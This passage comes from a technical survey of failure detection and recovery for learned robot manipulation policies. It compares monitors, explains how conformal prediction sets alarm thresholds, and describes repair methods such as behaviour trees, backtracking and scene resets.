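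STAC may also conflict with real-time chunking, which pulls each new chunk toward the previous one. The chunks that the robot executes then agree partly because of that pull. A monitor would presumably have to sample separate chunks without it, which takes more computation.

### Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions

Römer and colleagues built a monitor called FIPER that combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images *O* are. Two small networks take the policy's internal encoding of the images. One, *g*, has fixed random weights, and the other, *f*, is trained to match its output on images from successful runs. The score is the distance ‖*f*(*O*) − *g*(*O*)‖, which is small for images like those *f* was trained on and tends to be larger for others.

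The second score measures the policy's uncertainty about its next actions. FIPER samples a batch of chunks for the same images, sorts each coordinate of the actions into bins, and computes the entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over the bins. If half of the samples fall in one bin and half in another, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, however far apart the two bins are. If the samples spread evenly over eight bins, it is ln 8, or 2.08. The score is therefore low when the samples split between two clear options, such as left and right.

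FIPER sums each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only when both totals are high. Requiring both is meant to avoid stopping the robot for an unfamiliar tablecloth when the policy's choice of action is still clear, or for brief uncertainty about the action in a familiar scene, which is often harmless.

The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. Each simulated task used 50 successful runs for training and setting thresholds, and each real task used 10. FIPER detected 91% of failed runs but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful ones. On average, the alarm came after 30% of the maximum run length. These numbers are probably a little optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold and the length of the recent period based on results from the same five tasks, as they did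 for the competing methods.

FIPER detects more failures, and sooner, if either score alone can trigger the alarm. With a fixed threshold, this version detected 93% of failures after 20% of the maximum run length, but it raised an alarm in 57% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest using it where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive objects. But a robot that interrupts more than half of its successful runs will not be very useful, and its owner may be tempted to switch the monitor off.

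FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, uses only the images. As Römer and colleagues describe it, a model learns to turn random noise into image encodings like those from successful runs. The monitor then runs this process backwards on a new encoding and uses the size of the result as the score. A familiar scene should produce an ordinary sample of noise, while an unfamiliar one produces an unusually large value.

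In their comparison, this score had an average balanced accuracy of 69%, against 78% for FIPER and 68% for STAC. Such rankings depend heavily on the set-up. STAC scored 71% on a simulated block-pushing task, although Agia had reported more than 90% and the data came from the same project. Different thresholds and ways of adding up the score probably explain much of the gap.

The tests of Sentinel and FIPER caused failures by changing the objects or their starting positions, for example by using larger blocks or rotating a rope. They did not make the robot drop an object partway through a task, so the results don't show how soon after a drop either method would raise an alarm.

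### Why a confident policy can fail

If the arm drops the bowl halfway to the plate, the policy may still output the demonstrated motion in every sample. The samples then fall into the same bins, and their entropy is zero. The next chunk of actions continues the motion, so successive chunks agree. Even the image encoding may hardly change if the policy's network gives little weight to the bowl.

These scores measure how varied the policy's outputs are or how unusual its inputs are, not how likely the task is to succeed. A policy trained by imitation produces consistent outputs wherever the demonstrators all did the same thing, even when the reason for that action no longer applies.

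STAC showed this weakness when policies failed in a consistent way, such as steadily putting an object in the wrong place. It detected only 44% of those failures. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several measures based on the probabilities that OpenVLA assigns to its own actions. Their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 53%, which is no better than guessing. FIPER is vulnerable to the same problem because it raises an alarm only when action uncertainty is high.

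### Classifiers trained on labelled failures

A monitor can instead learn to detect failure from recorded runs that people or a simulator have labelled as successes or failures. SAFE, published in 2025, trains a small network on a VLA's internal activity, which may contain information that is not reflected in its actions. Park and colleagues point out a flaw in SAFE's training, which labels every moment of a failed run as "failure", including the good approach and grasp before the bowl slipped.

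Their own method, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same kind of labels but lets training find the bad moments. A small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, turns the VLA's internal activity into a failure score between 0 and 1. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, the main training penalty is

max(0, *m* − *s*<sub>fail</sub> + *s*<sub>success</sub>),

where *s*<sub>fail</sub> and *s*<sub>success</sub> are the highest scores in the two runs and *m* is a margin. The penalty is zero once the worst moment of the failed run scores at least *m* above the most suspicious moment of the successful one. A second penalty takes the steepest rise in a failed run's score as the probable start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

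The researchers kept some tasks out of training to test whether the detector works on new ones. The table compares its balanced accuracy on those tasks with that of the better-performing version of SAFE.

| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 83% | 78% |
| π0, the same simulated tasks | 89% | 80% |
| π0.5, a second simulated benchmark | 71% | 64% |
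| π0.5, real arm, cube tasks | 91% | 80% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | 97% | 88% |

These are averages over three threshold settings, meant to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs. Park and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 mark when each simulated failure began, and the alarms came close to those marks. But they report the timing as a fraction of the run, so readers can't tell whether an alarm came half a second or three seconds after a drop.

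Collecting labelled failures requires letting the robot fail, which is easy in simulation but can break things when the robot handles real glasses. The detector also depends on the internal activity of one policy, so retraining the policy probably means collecting new runs and training the detector again.

It is also hard to know what such a classifier has learned. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ask whether OpenVLA's internal activity contains signals associated with the steps before a failure when visual conditions change. If most failed runs happen under unusual lighting, a classifier can score well just by recognising the lighting. It would then raise false alarms when the policy succeeds under unusual lighting, and miss drops under normal lighting.

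### Prediction by a world model

A world model is a network that predicts what the robot's cameras and sensors will register next, given recent observations and actions. If it was trained only on normal runs, it should predict normal events well and others badly. A monitor can use the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual observations. It can also use the model's uncertainty, which is available before the next observation arrives.

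*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The main failure was a dropped cable, which is unusually close to the bowl example. A technician steered the robot remotely, so there was no learned policy whose actions or internal activity a monitor could use.

The model trained only on normal runs. With a threshold meant to allow 15% false alarms, the uncertainty score correctly classified 95% of failed runs and 88% of normal ones, while the prediction error correctly classified 88% of each. But the test set contained only nine failures and seven normal runs. The percentages are averages over repeated divisions of the 14 held-out normal runs, and the result for normal runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The results are encouraging but too uncertain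 to establish a precise error rate.

In one failed run, the uncertainty score rose quickly before the gripper dropped the cable. A robot needs this kind of early warning, although one example doesn't show how often it occurs. The score also rose during several abandoned attempts to grasp a cable, which were not failures. After the drop, when the cable was out of view, the score returned to normal because an arm without a cable was common in the training data. A monitor of this kind therefore has to keep a record of its alarms. If it uses only the current score, the danger will seem to have ended once the dropped object is out of view.

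### Vision-language models that judge images

A vision-language model can compare the scene with the instruction, which none of the other signals does directly. If the instruction is to put the bowl on the plate and the picture shows an empty plate, the step has failed, however confident the policy was. Sentinel's second part periodically sends a model such as GPT-4o the video so far, the task and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is still making progress. Together with STAC, this check raised detection of the consistent failures from 44% to 93%, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage points.

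GPT-4o needed video to recognize successful runs in the box-closing test. When it had only one image, it judged every run a failure. With video, it raised false alarms in 9% of successful runs.

AHA (Duan and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier model for detecting robot failures. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AHA was trained on simulated failures, each with a written reason, and that it handles only the types of failure in its training data. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot tore the cover off a book while moving it between containers. AHA reported a grasp failure, while Qi and colleagues' own model eventually described the damaged book.

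Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian to detect failures by comparing images from before and after each step of a task. The training data has more than 36,000 examples, including some of faulty plans. In simulation, they made the robot fail, for example by not closing the gripper. For real robots, they took videos of successful actions and either changed the written instruction or replaced the final image with the first one. The real images in the training data therefore show no drops or missed grasps.

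Guardian classified 86% of steps correctly on RoboFail, a set of real-robot failures, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 64% for AHA. On 140 steps that Pacaud and colleagues recorded while a policy controlled a real arm, Guardian and GPT-4o both scored 77%. This last test is the closest to actual use, and Guardian's special training gave it no advantage over GPT-4o there in judging whether a step had worked. Guardian also checks a step only after it ends, so it would detect the missing bowl only once the arm had finished moving to the plate.

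ARMOR, a model by Qi and colleagues, classifies a video as success or failure and explains why, then revises both the classification and the explanation over several rounds. Qi and colleagues trained it on many videos labelled only as success or failure, and on fewer with written explanations. Its accuracy was 92% and 99% on two simulated data sets but about 73% on two from real warehouses.

### The time budget

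An alarm is useful only if the robot can still act on it. The detection delay runs from the event to the alarm, and the switching delay runs from the alarm until the new behaviour takes effect. Together they must be shorter than the time until irreversible harm:

detection delay + switching delay < time to harm.

If the bowl is 0.3 metres from the edge and rolls at 0.2 metres per second, the time to harm is 1.5 seconds. Suppose the robot needs 0.12 seconds to compute a new chunk, as π0.5 did in the tests of real-time chunking, and another 0.7 seconds to move its hand into the bowl's path. That leaves 0.68 seconds for detection. If the robot must first finish a 1.6-second chunk, the bowl can fall before the robot responds, even if it detects the failure instantly.

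The table compares the computing time of several monitors with the movement of the bowl. The measurements come from different hardware, so small differences mean little.

| Monitor | Trains on labelled failures | Time per judgement | Distance the bowl rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | Yes | 0.001 s | 0.2 mm |
| World model of Ward and colleagues | No | under 0.11 s | 2 cm |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as used by Park and colleagues | No | 2.3 s | 47 cm |
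| ARMOR | Yes | 8–11 s | 1.6–2.2 m |
| GPT-4o, as used by Agia | No | 14 s on average | 2.8 m |

All three vision-language models take longer than the whole time budget. The GPT-4o figure comes from work first published in 2024 and includes the time to connect to a cloud service, so current services may well be faster. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, still took 2.3 seconds on a single local graphics processor. These models suit problems that don't need an immediate response, such as a bowl that has come to rest upside down. *CycleVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the waiting by having the policy estimate its own progress through each step and call a vision-language model near the end to predict whether the step will fail.

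Computing time is only part of the detection delay, because the signal also takes time to build up. Hide-and-Seek averages the internal activity of π0 over eight steps, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 steps per second, hundreds of times as long as the computation itself. Park and colleagues left methods that sample many chunks out of the real-robot tests because those methods were too slow.

Published detection times can't be used directly in the budget. Agia measured them from the start of the run, and Römer and colleagues give them as fractions of the maximum run length. In the chair test, GPT-4o's average detection time was 12.9 seconds, less than its average response time of 14.0 seconds. The detection time therefore probably marks the end of the video that the model judged, not when its answer arrived. A useful test would record when the object leaves the gripper and when the robot's motion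 changes in response.

### Task failure and danger

These monitors look for signs that the task will fail, but task failure is a poor guide to danger. If the arm knocks over a glass and still completes the task, the usual scoring counts an alarm at that moment as false.

Training on successful runs can make this worse. Fan and colleagues found that many successful runs break a safety limit, and a monitor trained on such runs will classify much rough handling as normal. Developers should first remove the unsafe successes from the training data, which requires a separate safety check.

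Agia assigns urgency according to how the policy behaves. Erratic behaviour may cause collisions, so STAC has to detect it quickly. The slower vision-language model handles consistent failures, which supposedly need no immediate response. This is reasonable for a robot that has stalled beside a chair, but it fails for the bowl, because the urgency there depends on the bowl's position and speed rather than on the policy's behaviour. The arm keeps moving smoothly toward the plate, so STAC has nothing to detect, even though the bowl will fall in 1.5 seconds.

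A monitor for danger therefore needs to track the objects and people that could be harmed. For the bowl, it could estimate the time left by dividing the distance to the table edge by the bowl's speed, and raise an alarm before that time falls below the switching delay. It could do this without judging whether the task will succeed. However, someone would have to list the table edge as a hazard beforehand, and the monitor would lose track of the bowl whenever the arm blocked the camera's view.

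## Setting the alarm threshold, and what its guarantee covers

Most of these monitors output a score that rises as a run looks worse, so the developer must decide how high it can go before the robot stops. Lowering this threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more good runs. The scores have no natural units, and a threshold that suits one task may be useless for another. Many developers therefore use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from the scores of past runs and limits how often one kind of error occurs.

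### From successful runs to a threshold

The usual version needs only successful runs. The developer first picks α, the share of successful runs in which a false alarm is acceptable. The robot then repeats the task until it has *n* successes that played no part in training the monitor. The monitor raises an alarm in a run exactly when the run's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the developer needs only that one number from each run. After sorting the *n* numbers from lowest to highest, the developer takes as the threshold the one at rank

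*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this rule on four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Their score measures how unusual the latest image is, given earlier images and the commanded movements. For each task they recorded 19 successful runs and set α = 0.05. The rank is then 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores.

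Suppose the robot completes a twentieth run successfully under the same conditions. Nothing distinguishes this run from the others except that it came last, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm only if it takes the top place, which has a probability of 1 in 20, or 5%. In general, the new score must take one of the *n* + 1 − *k* places above the threshold, which has a probability of (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1). The choice of *k* keeps this probability at or below α, and ties can only lower it.

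The argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the scores. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, explains this as drawing the old and new cases from the same pool. The argument works for any score, even one that is a poor guide to failure. The moments within a run don't have to be independent either. As Ward and colleagues point out, successive camera images resemble each other, but with one number per run, only the runs have to be exchangeable.

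The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new run, and leaving it out can raise the probability of a false alarm above α. With 20 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the correct rank is 20, but without the "+ 1" it is 20 × 0.95 = 19. The threshold is then the second-highest score, and the probability of a false alarm is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents another failure detector, uses the uncorrected value and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

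The formula also determines how many runs a given α requires. If *k* is larger than *n*, no finite threshold satisfies the bound, so α must be at least 1/(*n* + 1), which is 9.1% for ten runs. Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on ten runs for each of their real tasks and averaged the results over nominal false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. By this formula, ten runs are enough only for the 10% setting.

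### Thresholds that change during a run

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for example when the gripper closes, so many monitors use a threshold that varies with time. Park and colleagues use 30% of their calibration runs to find the average score at each moment. For each run in the other 70%, they record the furthest its score rises above that average, after scaling, and apply the conformal rule to those numbers. Each run again contributes a single number, so the bound still covers the whole run.

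A simpler method takes a separate quantile at each moment, but the guarantee no longer holds. If a run had 20 independent moments, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. This helps explain why FIPER, using separate quantiles, raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. With the two threshold types that Römer and colleagues' proof covers, the rate was 13% or 16%, but FIPER detected only 59% or 72% of failures.

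Even 13% is more than the 10% that the loosest setting allows. The tests included successful runs in altered scenes, which the proof doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also trained part of the monitor on the runs they used to set the threshold, which their proof doesn't allow. A network tends to give lower scores to runs it trained on than to new ones, so the threshold may have been too low.

### What the bound leaves out

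A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms, so meeting the limit does not show that a monitor detects failures. Huang and colleagues calibrated separate thresholds for a camera on the robot's wrist and a fixed camera, both with α = 0.05. With the wrist camera, the detector found 306 of 320 failures and raised two false alarms in 80 successful runs. With the fixed camera, it raised no false alarms but found only 46% of the failures. An adaptation of Ward and colleagues' uncertainty score, also with the fixed camera and the same α, found fewer than 2% of the failures.

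Each bound also covers only one camera. If either camera can stop the robot, the two 5% bounds together guarantee only that at most 10% of successful runs have a false alarm.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developer might have recorded. A set that happens to include no awkward successes gives a low threshold and more false alarms later. If the runs are independent, a threshold set at the highest of 19 scores has a 38% chance (0.95<sup>19</sup>) of a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and a 14% chance of one above 10%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, in which the bound must hold with a chosen probability for the particular calibration set. For 90% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, a threshold at the highest score needs 45 successful runs instead of 19.

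The bound also does not hold for each scene separately. Suppose a glass stands beside the bowl in one run out of ten. If a monitor raises a false alarm in half of the successful runs with the glass and in none without it, its overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but its owner would find it close to useless around glasses. The developer could calibrate separately for scenes with a glass, but this takes another 19 successful runs for each type of scene.

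Finally, Ward and colleagues say the guarantee does not strictly hold in use, because the surroundings and the operator's behaviour change, hardware wears and sensors drift. They recommend adapting or refitting the threshold over time. They also state that their method violates the formal assumption of exchangeability. The share of normal runs they classified correctly did not always match the 85% they had set, which they attribute mainly to having few normal runs. With seven runs for calibration and seven for testing, large deviations are likely even if conditions stay the same. Seven test runs also can't give a rate of exactly 85%, because six out of seven is 86% and five is 71%.

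Using the monitor on a new task is a larger change. Park and colleagues calibrate on tasks the detector has seen and test on others, where they say exchangeability "holds approximately". They note that this is standard practice because runs of the new tasks aren't available beforehand. But if exchangeability is only approximate, the nominal false-alarm rate on a new task is an estimate rather than a bound. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is more careful. It keeps the same threshold in altered scenes, but limits the guarantee to successful runs under the original conditions and relies on measured results for the rest.

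### During and after a recovery

Recovery itself changes the conditions. The calibration runs ended in success, mostly without a serious mishap, so few of them will show an arm reaching toward the table edge or turning over a bowl. Such scenes may produce high scores even when the recovery is going well, and the monitor may interrupt the recovery as a result. The guarantee does not cover this case, because it limits the chance of any alarm in an ordinary successful run, and a run is no longer ordinary once an alarm has started a recovery.

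The alarm can also miss a failure. Huang and colleagues' system does not deal with recovery, and its score depends on what the camera saw a moment earlier. They warn that the score may weaken when that history is already abnormal, so a second drop during a recovery could score lower than the first.

After a successful recovery, a threshold that varies with time may also not match the part of the task the robot is doing. If the robot spent eight seconds retrieving the bowl, it may be closing its gripper at a moment when, in the calibration runs, it was lowering the bowl onto the plate.

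*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a related problem for groups of controlled machines. When the system updates its safety margins, the machines behave differently, which changes the scores, so the guarantee based on the old scores may no longer hold. A robot that changes course after an alarm also changes the situations its monitor has to handle.

Developers could calibrate a separate threshold on successful recoveries. With α = 0.05, they would again need at least 19. On the inexpensive arm that Yu and Qiu tested, π0.5 recovered eight times in 80 runs. At that rate, collecting 19 recoveries would take 190 attempts if all were usable and about 240 if a fifth were not. The new bound would apply only to recoveries from a similar mixture of failures, so a threshold calibrated on second attempts at a grasp would offer little assurance when the robot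 chases a rolling bowl.

### How many alarms are true

Even when the bound holds, most alarms can be false. Suppose a robot tries to put a bowl on a plate 100 times and fails twice. A monitor that detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful attempts gives, on average, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 true alarms and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false ones. About three out of four alarms therefore start a recovery the robot did not need.

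If *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This share falls as the policy improves. With one failure in 200 runs, only about 7% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. The problem doesn't show up in tests because researchers include many failures to measure detection. Huang and colleagues tested four times as many failures as successes, so more than 99% of the wrist-camera alarms in their results were true. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but two failures in 100 runs, the share would be 44%.

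At that failure rate, a detector that catches 80% of failures would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.18% for nine in ten of its alarms to be true. The conformal rule then needs about 550 successful calibration runs. The higher threshold would probably also miss more failures, unless the score separates failures from successes very well.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. The procedure certifies a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate together, and returns no threshold if the data can't support both. Certifying detection requires labelled failures. The paper uses the two rates to derive a lower limit on the share of alarms that are true. In simulated tests on unfamiliar tasks, the procedure met its targets much more often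 than ordinary conformal thresholds met theirs. But the false-alarm targets ranged from 10% to 50%. With a 10% false-alarm rate and two failures in every 100 runs, only 17% of alarms would be true, even if the monitor detected every failure. Any lower limit on this share also depends on how often the robot fails, which may differ between testing and use in a kitchen.

A true alarm may still come too late. *RESCUE* (2026) estimates the point in a failed run after which a given intervention can no longer save the task, and finds that alarms often come after that point. In runs where the robot dropped an object, the point came a median of 34 steps before the drop if the policy simply continued. Scripted recovery movements changed the result substantially, so the value of an alarm depends on what the robot can do in response.

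### Calibrating on altered scenes

If the threshold fails because new scenes differ from the calibration scenes, one remedy is to calibrate on more varied scenes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) do this for SAFE, the detector that reads a VLA's internal activity. They add distracting objects or clutter to a scene, reword the instruction, or do both, then rerun the unchanged policy and label each run as a success or failure. They use these runs along with the original ones to train the detector and set its threshold.

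They tested the detectors in simulation and on a real arm, with further changes such as unfamiliar objects, different lighting and new starting positions. The main measure is F1, or 2*dq*/(*d* + *q*), where *d* is the detection rate and *q* is the share of alarms that are true. The table gives the average F1 over thresholds with α from 0.1 to 0.9, and the F1 for calling every run a failure.

| Policy and test | Always "failure" | SAFE | SAFECAST |
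|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every row. However, the comparison covers only changed conditions, so it does not show how much accuracy SAFE lost because of the change or how much of that loss SAFECAST recovered.

For π0 on the real arm, labeling every run a failure gives a higher F1 than either detector. That rule would be useless in practice, and it scores well because about 58% of the test runs failed. But the detectors' low scores are still a concern. At α = 0.05, which is closer to what a household robot would need, SAFECAST's F1 for this policy was 0.24 and SAFE's was 0.15. An F1 of 0.24 corresponds to detecting roughly one failure in seven.

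Rajaprakash and colleagues also measured how well the scores separate failed runs from successful ones across the thresholds. The separation improved in all four tests. The largest improvement, for OpenVLA, was the only one that lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

Adding altered scenes when setting the threshold, without retraining the detector, can make failure detection worse. At the strictest setting, α = 0.02, this lowered F1 in all four tests. Successful runs in cluttered scenes probably have higher scores, which raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss more failures. The detector itself has to be retrained to distinguish clutter from failure.

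Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried adding different lighting, table surfaces and sentence forms, but these larger mixtures generally did worse than the original combination of distracting objects and reworded instructions. They acknowledge that performance may fall when the robot meets a change outside the training set, and that their method does not restore exchangeability. A developer who adds only clutter and reworded instructions has therefore not calibrated the alarm for changes such as a bowl rolling toward the edge of the table.

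### Updating the threshold during use

A monitor can also adjust to changes as they happen. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) updates both its failure score and its threshold after each run, using only the run's outcome. The threshold follows adaptive conformal inference, which is designed to keep the long-run error rate at the chosen level even when conditions change. The paper also describes AdaptNC, which adapts both the score and the threshold using stored past examples.

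Applied to false alarms, the basic rule replaces the fixed α with a value that changes after each successful run *t*:

α<sub>*t*+1</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> + γ(α − *e*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a false alarm lowers α<sub>*t*</sub> by 0.0095, which makes the next alarm less likely. Each success without an alarm raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one successful run in 20 has a false alarm.

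This guarantee covers only the average over many runs, so it allows long periods of poor performance. If the lighting changes and six successful runs in a row set off false alarms, α<sub>*t*</sub> falls from 0.05 to below zero. The basic rule then turns the alarm off for at least 14 more runs, until enough successes have passed without a false alarm. The long-run average stays on target, but a bowl that falls during those runs sets off no alarm. Later variants of the method, which *Streaming Failure Forecasting* also draws on, may reduce this problem.

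The rule also requires knowing which alarms were false, which is hard to determine when the robot responds to them. If the arm stops, picks up the bowl again and completes the task, nobody knows whether the original motion would have succeeded. In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment of the alarm and let the policy continue. On a real robot, they would have to ignore some alarms, which they could only do safely where nothing can break. The threshold would then adapt to the least dangerous scenes.

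## Replanning and repair around an unchanged policy

After an alarm, software around the policy has to decide what the robot does next. If a bowl has slipped out of the gripper, the software must find it, check whether the rest of the plan still makes sense, choose and carry out a repair, check the result and return to the original task. Most of the systems in this section use a frozen policy, whose weights stay unchanged while other components detect and repair its failures. Developers can then add a repair without retraining the policy, and earlier tests of the policy on its own still apply.

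### Checking whether the plan still holds

One way to check a plan is to write down what must be true before each step, as PLANEX did for Shakey. Many robots now do this with a behaviour tree, a structure that game developers first used to control computer characters. The software goes through the tree from the top many times per second, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or "running". Condition nodes check a fact, and action nodes start or continue a movement. Sequence and fallback nodes combine these. A sequence goes through its children in order until one returns failure or "running", while a fallback goes through them until one returns success or "running".

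A small tree for the bowl looks like this:

- Fallback
  - Condition: the bowl is on the plate
  - Sequence
    - Fallback
      - Condition: the bowl is in the gripper
      - Action: pick up the bowl
    - Action: place the bowl on the plate

If the robot drops the bowl on the way to the plate, both conditions fail on the next pass, so the tree starts the pick-up action again. The software checks the conditions on every pass, so recovery needs no separate alarm or new plan. To deal with the glass, a developer could add a condition that the path to the bowl is clear and an action that moves the glass aside. An action node can use a learned policy by sending it an instruction such as "pick up the bowl".

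A tree can only choose actions that someone put into it, which makes it easier to inspect than a neural network. But someone also has to write the conditions, and other software has to judge from camera images whether they are met. If the arm hides the bowl from the camera, the software may conclude that the gripper still holds it. If the bowl falls on the floor and no branch covers that case, the whole tree fails.

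### Plans from language models

Writing a tree for every household task would take too long, so many researchers have a language model produce the steps. In Inner Monologue (2022), the model receives written feedback during the task, such as whether the last step succeeded, and uses it to choose the next step. In DoReMi (2024), the language model also writes constraints that should hold during a step, such as the bowl staying in the gripper. A vision-language model checks these constraints while the robot moves, so the robot can react to a drop before the step ends.

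In Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind announced in September 2025, a vision-language model plans the task and passes each step in ordinary language to a VLA that moves the robot.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the monitor on real robots. Before the task starts, the monitor turns the instruction into an explicit condition for completion. While the policy acts, the monitor checks this condition periodically and, at shorter intervals, compares recent images with the initial scene to decide whether to intervene. If it intervenes, it writes a repair instruction, such as "push the stuck ring down". After the repair, it checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt, though objects need not be back in their exact places. The arm then returns to its home pose and the policy starts again. These checks do much the same job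 as the conditions in a behaviour tree, but a model writes them for each new task.

A plan's success also depends on how well the policy carries out each step. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) measured this in RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. Its policy completed 80% of the benchmark's single-skill tasks. The success rate fell to 19% when a planner used the policy for 20 longer tasks, which had 2 to 15 subtasks and required the robot to move between work areas.

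Compounding failures could explain much of this fall, since seven independent subtasks that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 21% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the planner chose bad steps. The longer tasks also involved driving the robot into position, so the 80% figure may not apply to every subtask.

Le Fil Robotique's *Résoudre la manipulation mobile* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study on a French news site, lists three main sources of failure: planning the task, driving to a suitable position, and handling the objects there. According to this summary, four added components raised the success rate from 19% to 47% while the policy stayed frozen. One component corrects the position of the robot's base so that the arm can reach the object. This correction also matters for recovery, because a robot parked too far from the table can't pick up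 the bowl by retrying.

### Retrying from an earlier position

The simplest repair is to let the policy try again. After a failure, however, the arm is often in a position that the training data barely covers. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, therefore move the arm back before the policy retries. Putting a displaced bowl back is a manipulation task in itself, but a controller can reverse the arm's own movement without knowing anything about the task. Their system, Backtrack, works as follows:

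1. Each time the policy produces an action chunk, a small network reads the policy's internal activity and estimates the probability *p* that the run will fail.
2. If *p* exceeds a threshold *t*, the controller pauses the policy.
3. The controller replays the arm's recent movements in reverse. It reverses the gripper commands too, so the gripper opens again when the arm passes the point where it closed.
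4. The arm stops after a fixed number of steps. In another version, it stops once *p* has fallen below a second, lower threshold, within a minimum and maximum distance.
5. The policy takes over again with the same instruction. The controller ignores *p* for the next 50 steps, so that it does not react at once to the state it has just left. After three retreats, it stops intervening for the rest of the run.

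The controller records how far the arm actually moved, not what the policy commanded. If the arm has been pressing against the table, reversing the commands would lift it further than it came down.

For π0.5, the main tests used a threshold of 0.99 and a retreat of 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 20 steps per second. Backtrack does not put the bowl back, turn it over or move the glass out of the way, and the returning arm may push objects further.

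A retreat can also spoil a run that was going well. Let *S* and *F* be the shares of runs that the policy completes and fails on its own. If retreats rescue a share *c* of the failures and spoil a share *b* of the successes, the success rate changes by

*cF* − *bS*.

On LIBERO-Object, one of the study's four groups of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeds in 99.2% of runs. Even a repair method that rescued every failure would lower this rate if it also spoiled 1% of the successes. Backtrack made almost no difference on these tasks, changing the success rates of the three policies tested by between −0.20 and +0.16 percentage points.

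Unneeded retreats are common. On LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks, Backtrack intervened in 34% of π0-FAST's runs, although the policy fails only 15% of runs on its own. At least 19% of runs therefore included a retreat the policy did not need. Most of those runs must still have succeeded, because only 7.6% of all runs failed. But for π0.5, a lower threshold combined with longer retreats reduced success by 1.9 points.

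In MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, Landeg and Tambe also tried putting the arm back instantly, which no real robot can do. This raised success by 5.7 points, while physically reversing the movement raised it by 2.8. Physical reversal may therefore lose about half of the possible gain because the return is inexact and takes time.

### Restoring the scene

If the bowl lies upside down, moving the arm back is not enough. In *FLARE*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between "retry" and "reset". They train retrying into the main policy, so that policy is not frozen. A reset calls a separately trained skill that restores an object, for example by setting a toppled coffee pod upright. This is different from returning the arm to a known pose, which Recova does after a repair.

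The number of reset skills depends on how many objects the robot can move. For each skill, *FLARE* used 20 human demonstrations, expanded to 500 by varying the arm's pose. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the skills each task needs by analysing videos of failed runs. Its instructions define the object to reset as the first one the robot has to handle, which may not be the one that needs restoring. If a coffee capsule is jammed under a closed lid, for example, the object to reset is the lid, because the robot must open it to reach the capsule.

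During a run, the monitor only checks for faults described in its prompt. For a task with three interlocking blocks, it is given two faulty states and reports which of them, if any, appears in the current image. This is easier than an open-ended diagnosis, but someone has to anticipate the faults. *FLARE* also leaves out cases that its skills can't repair, such as an object on the floor or a toppled coffee machine that is too large for the gripper to turn.

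### Choosing a repair by its predicted outcome

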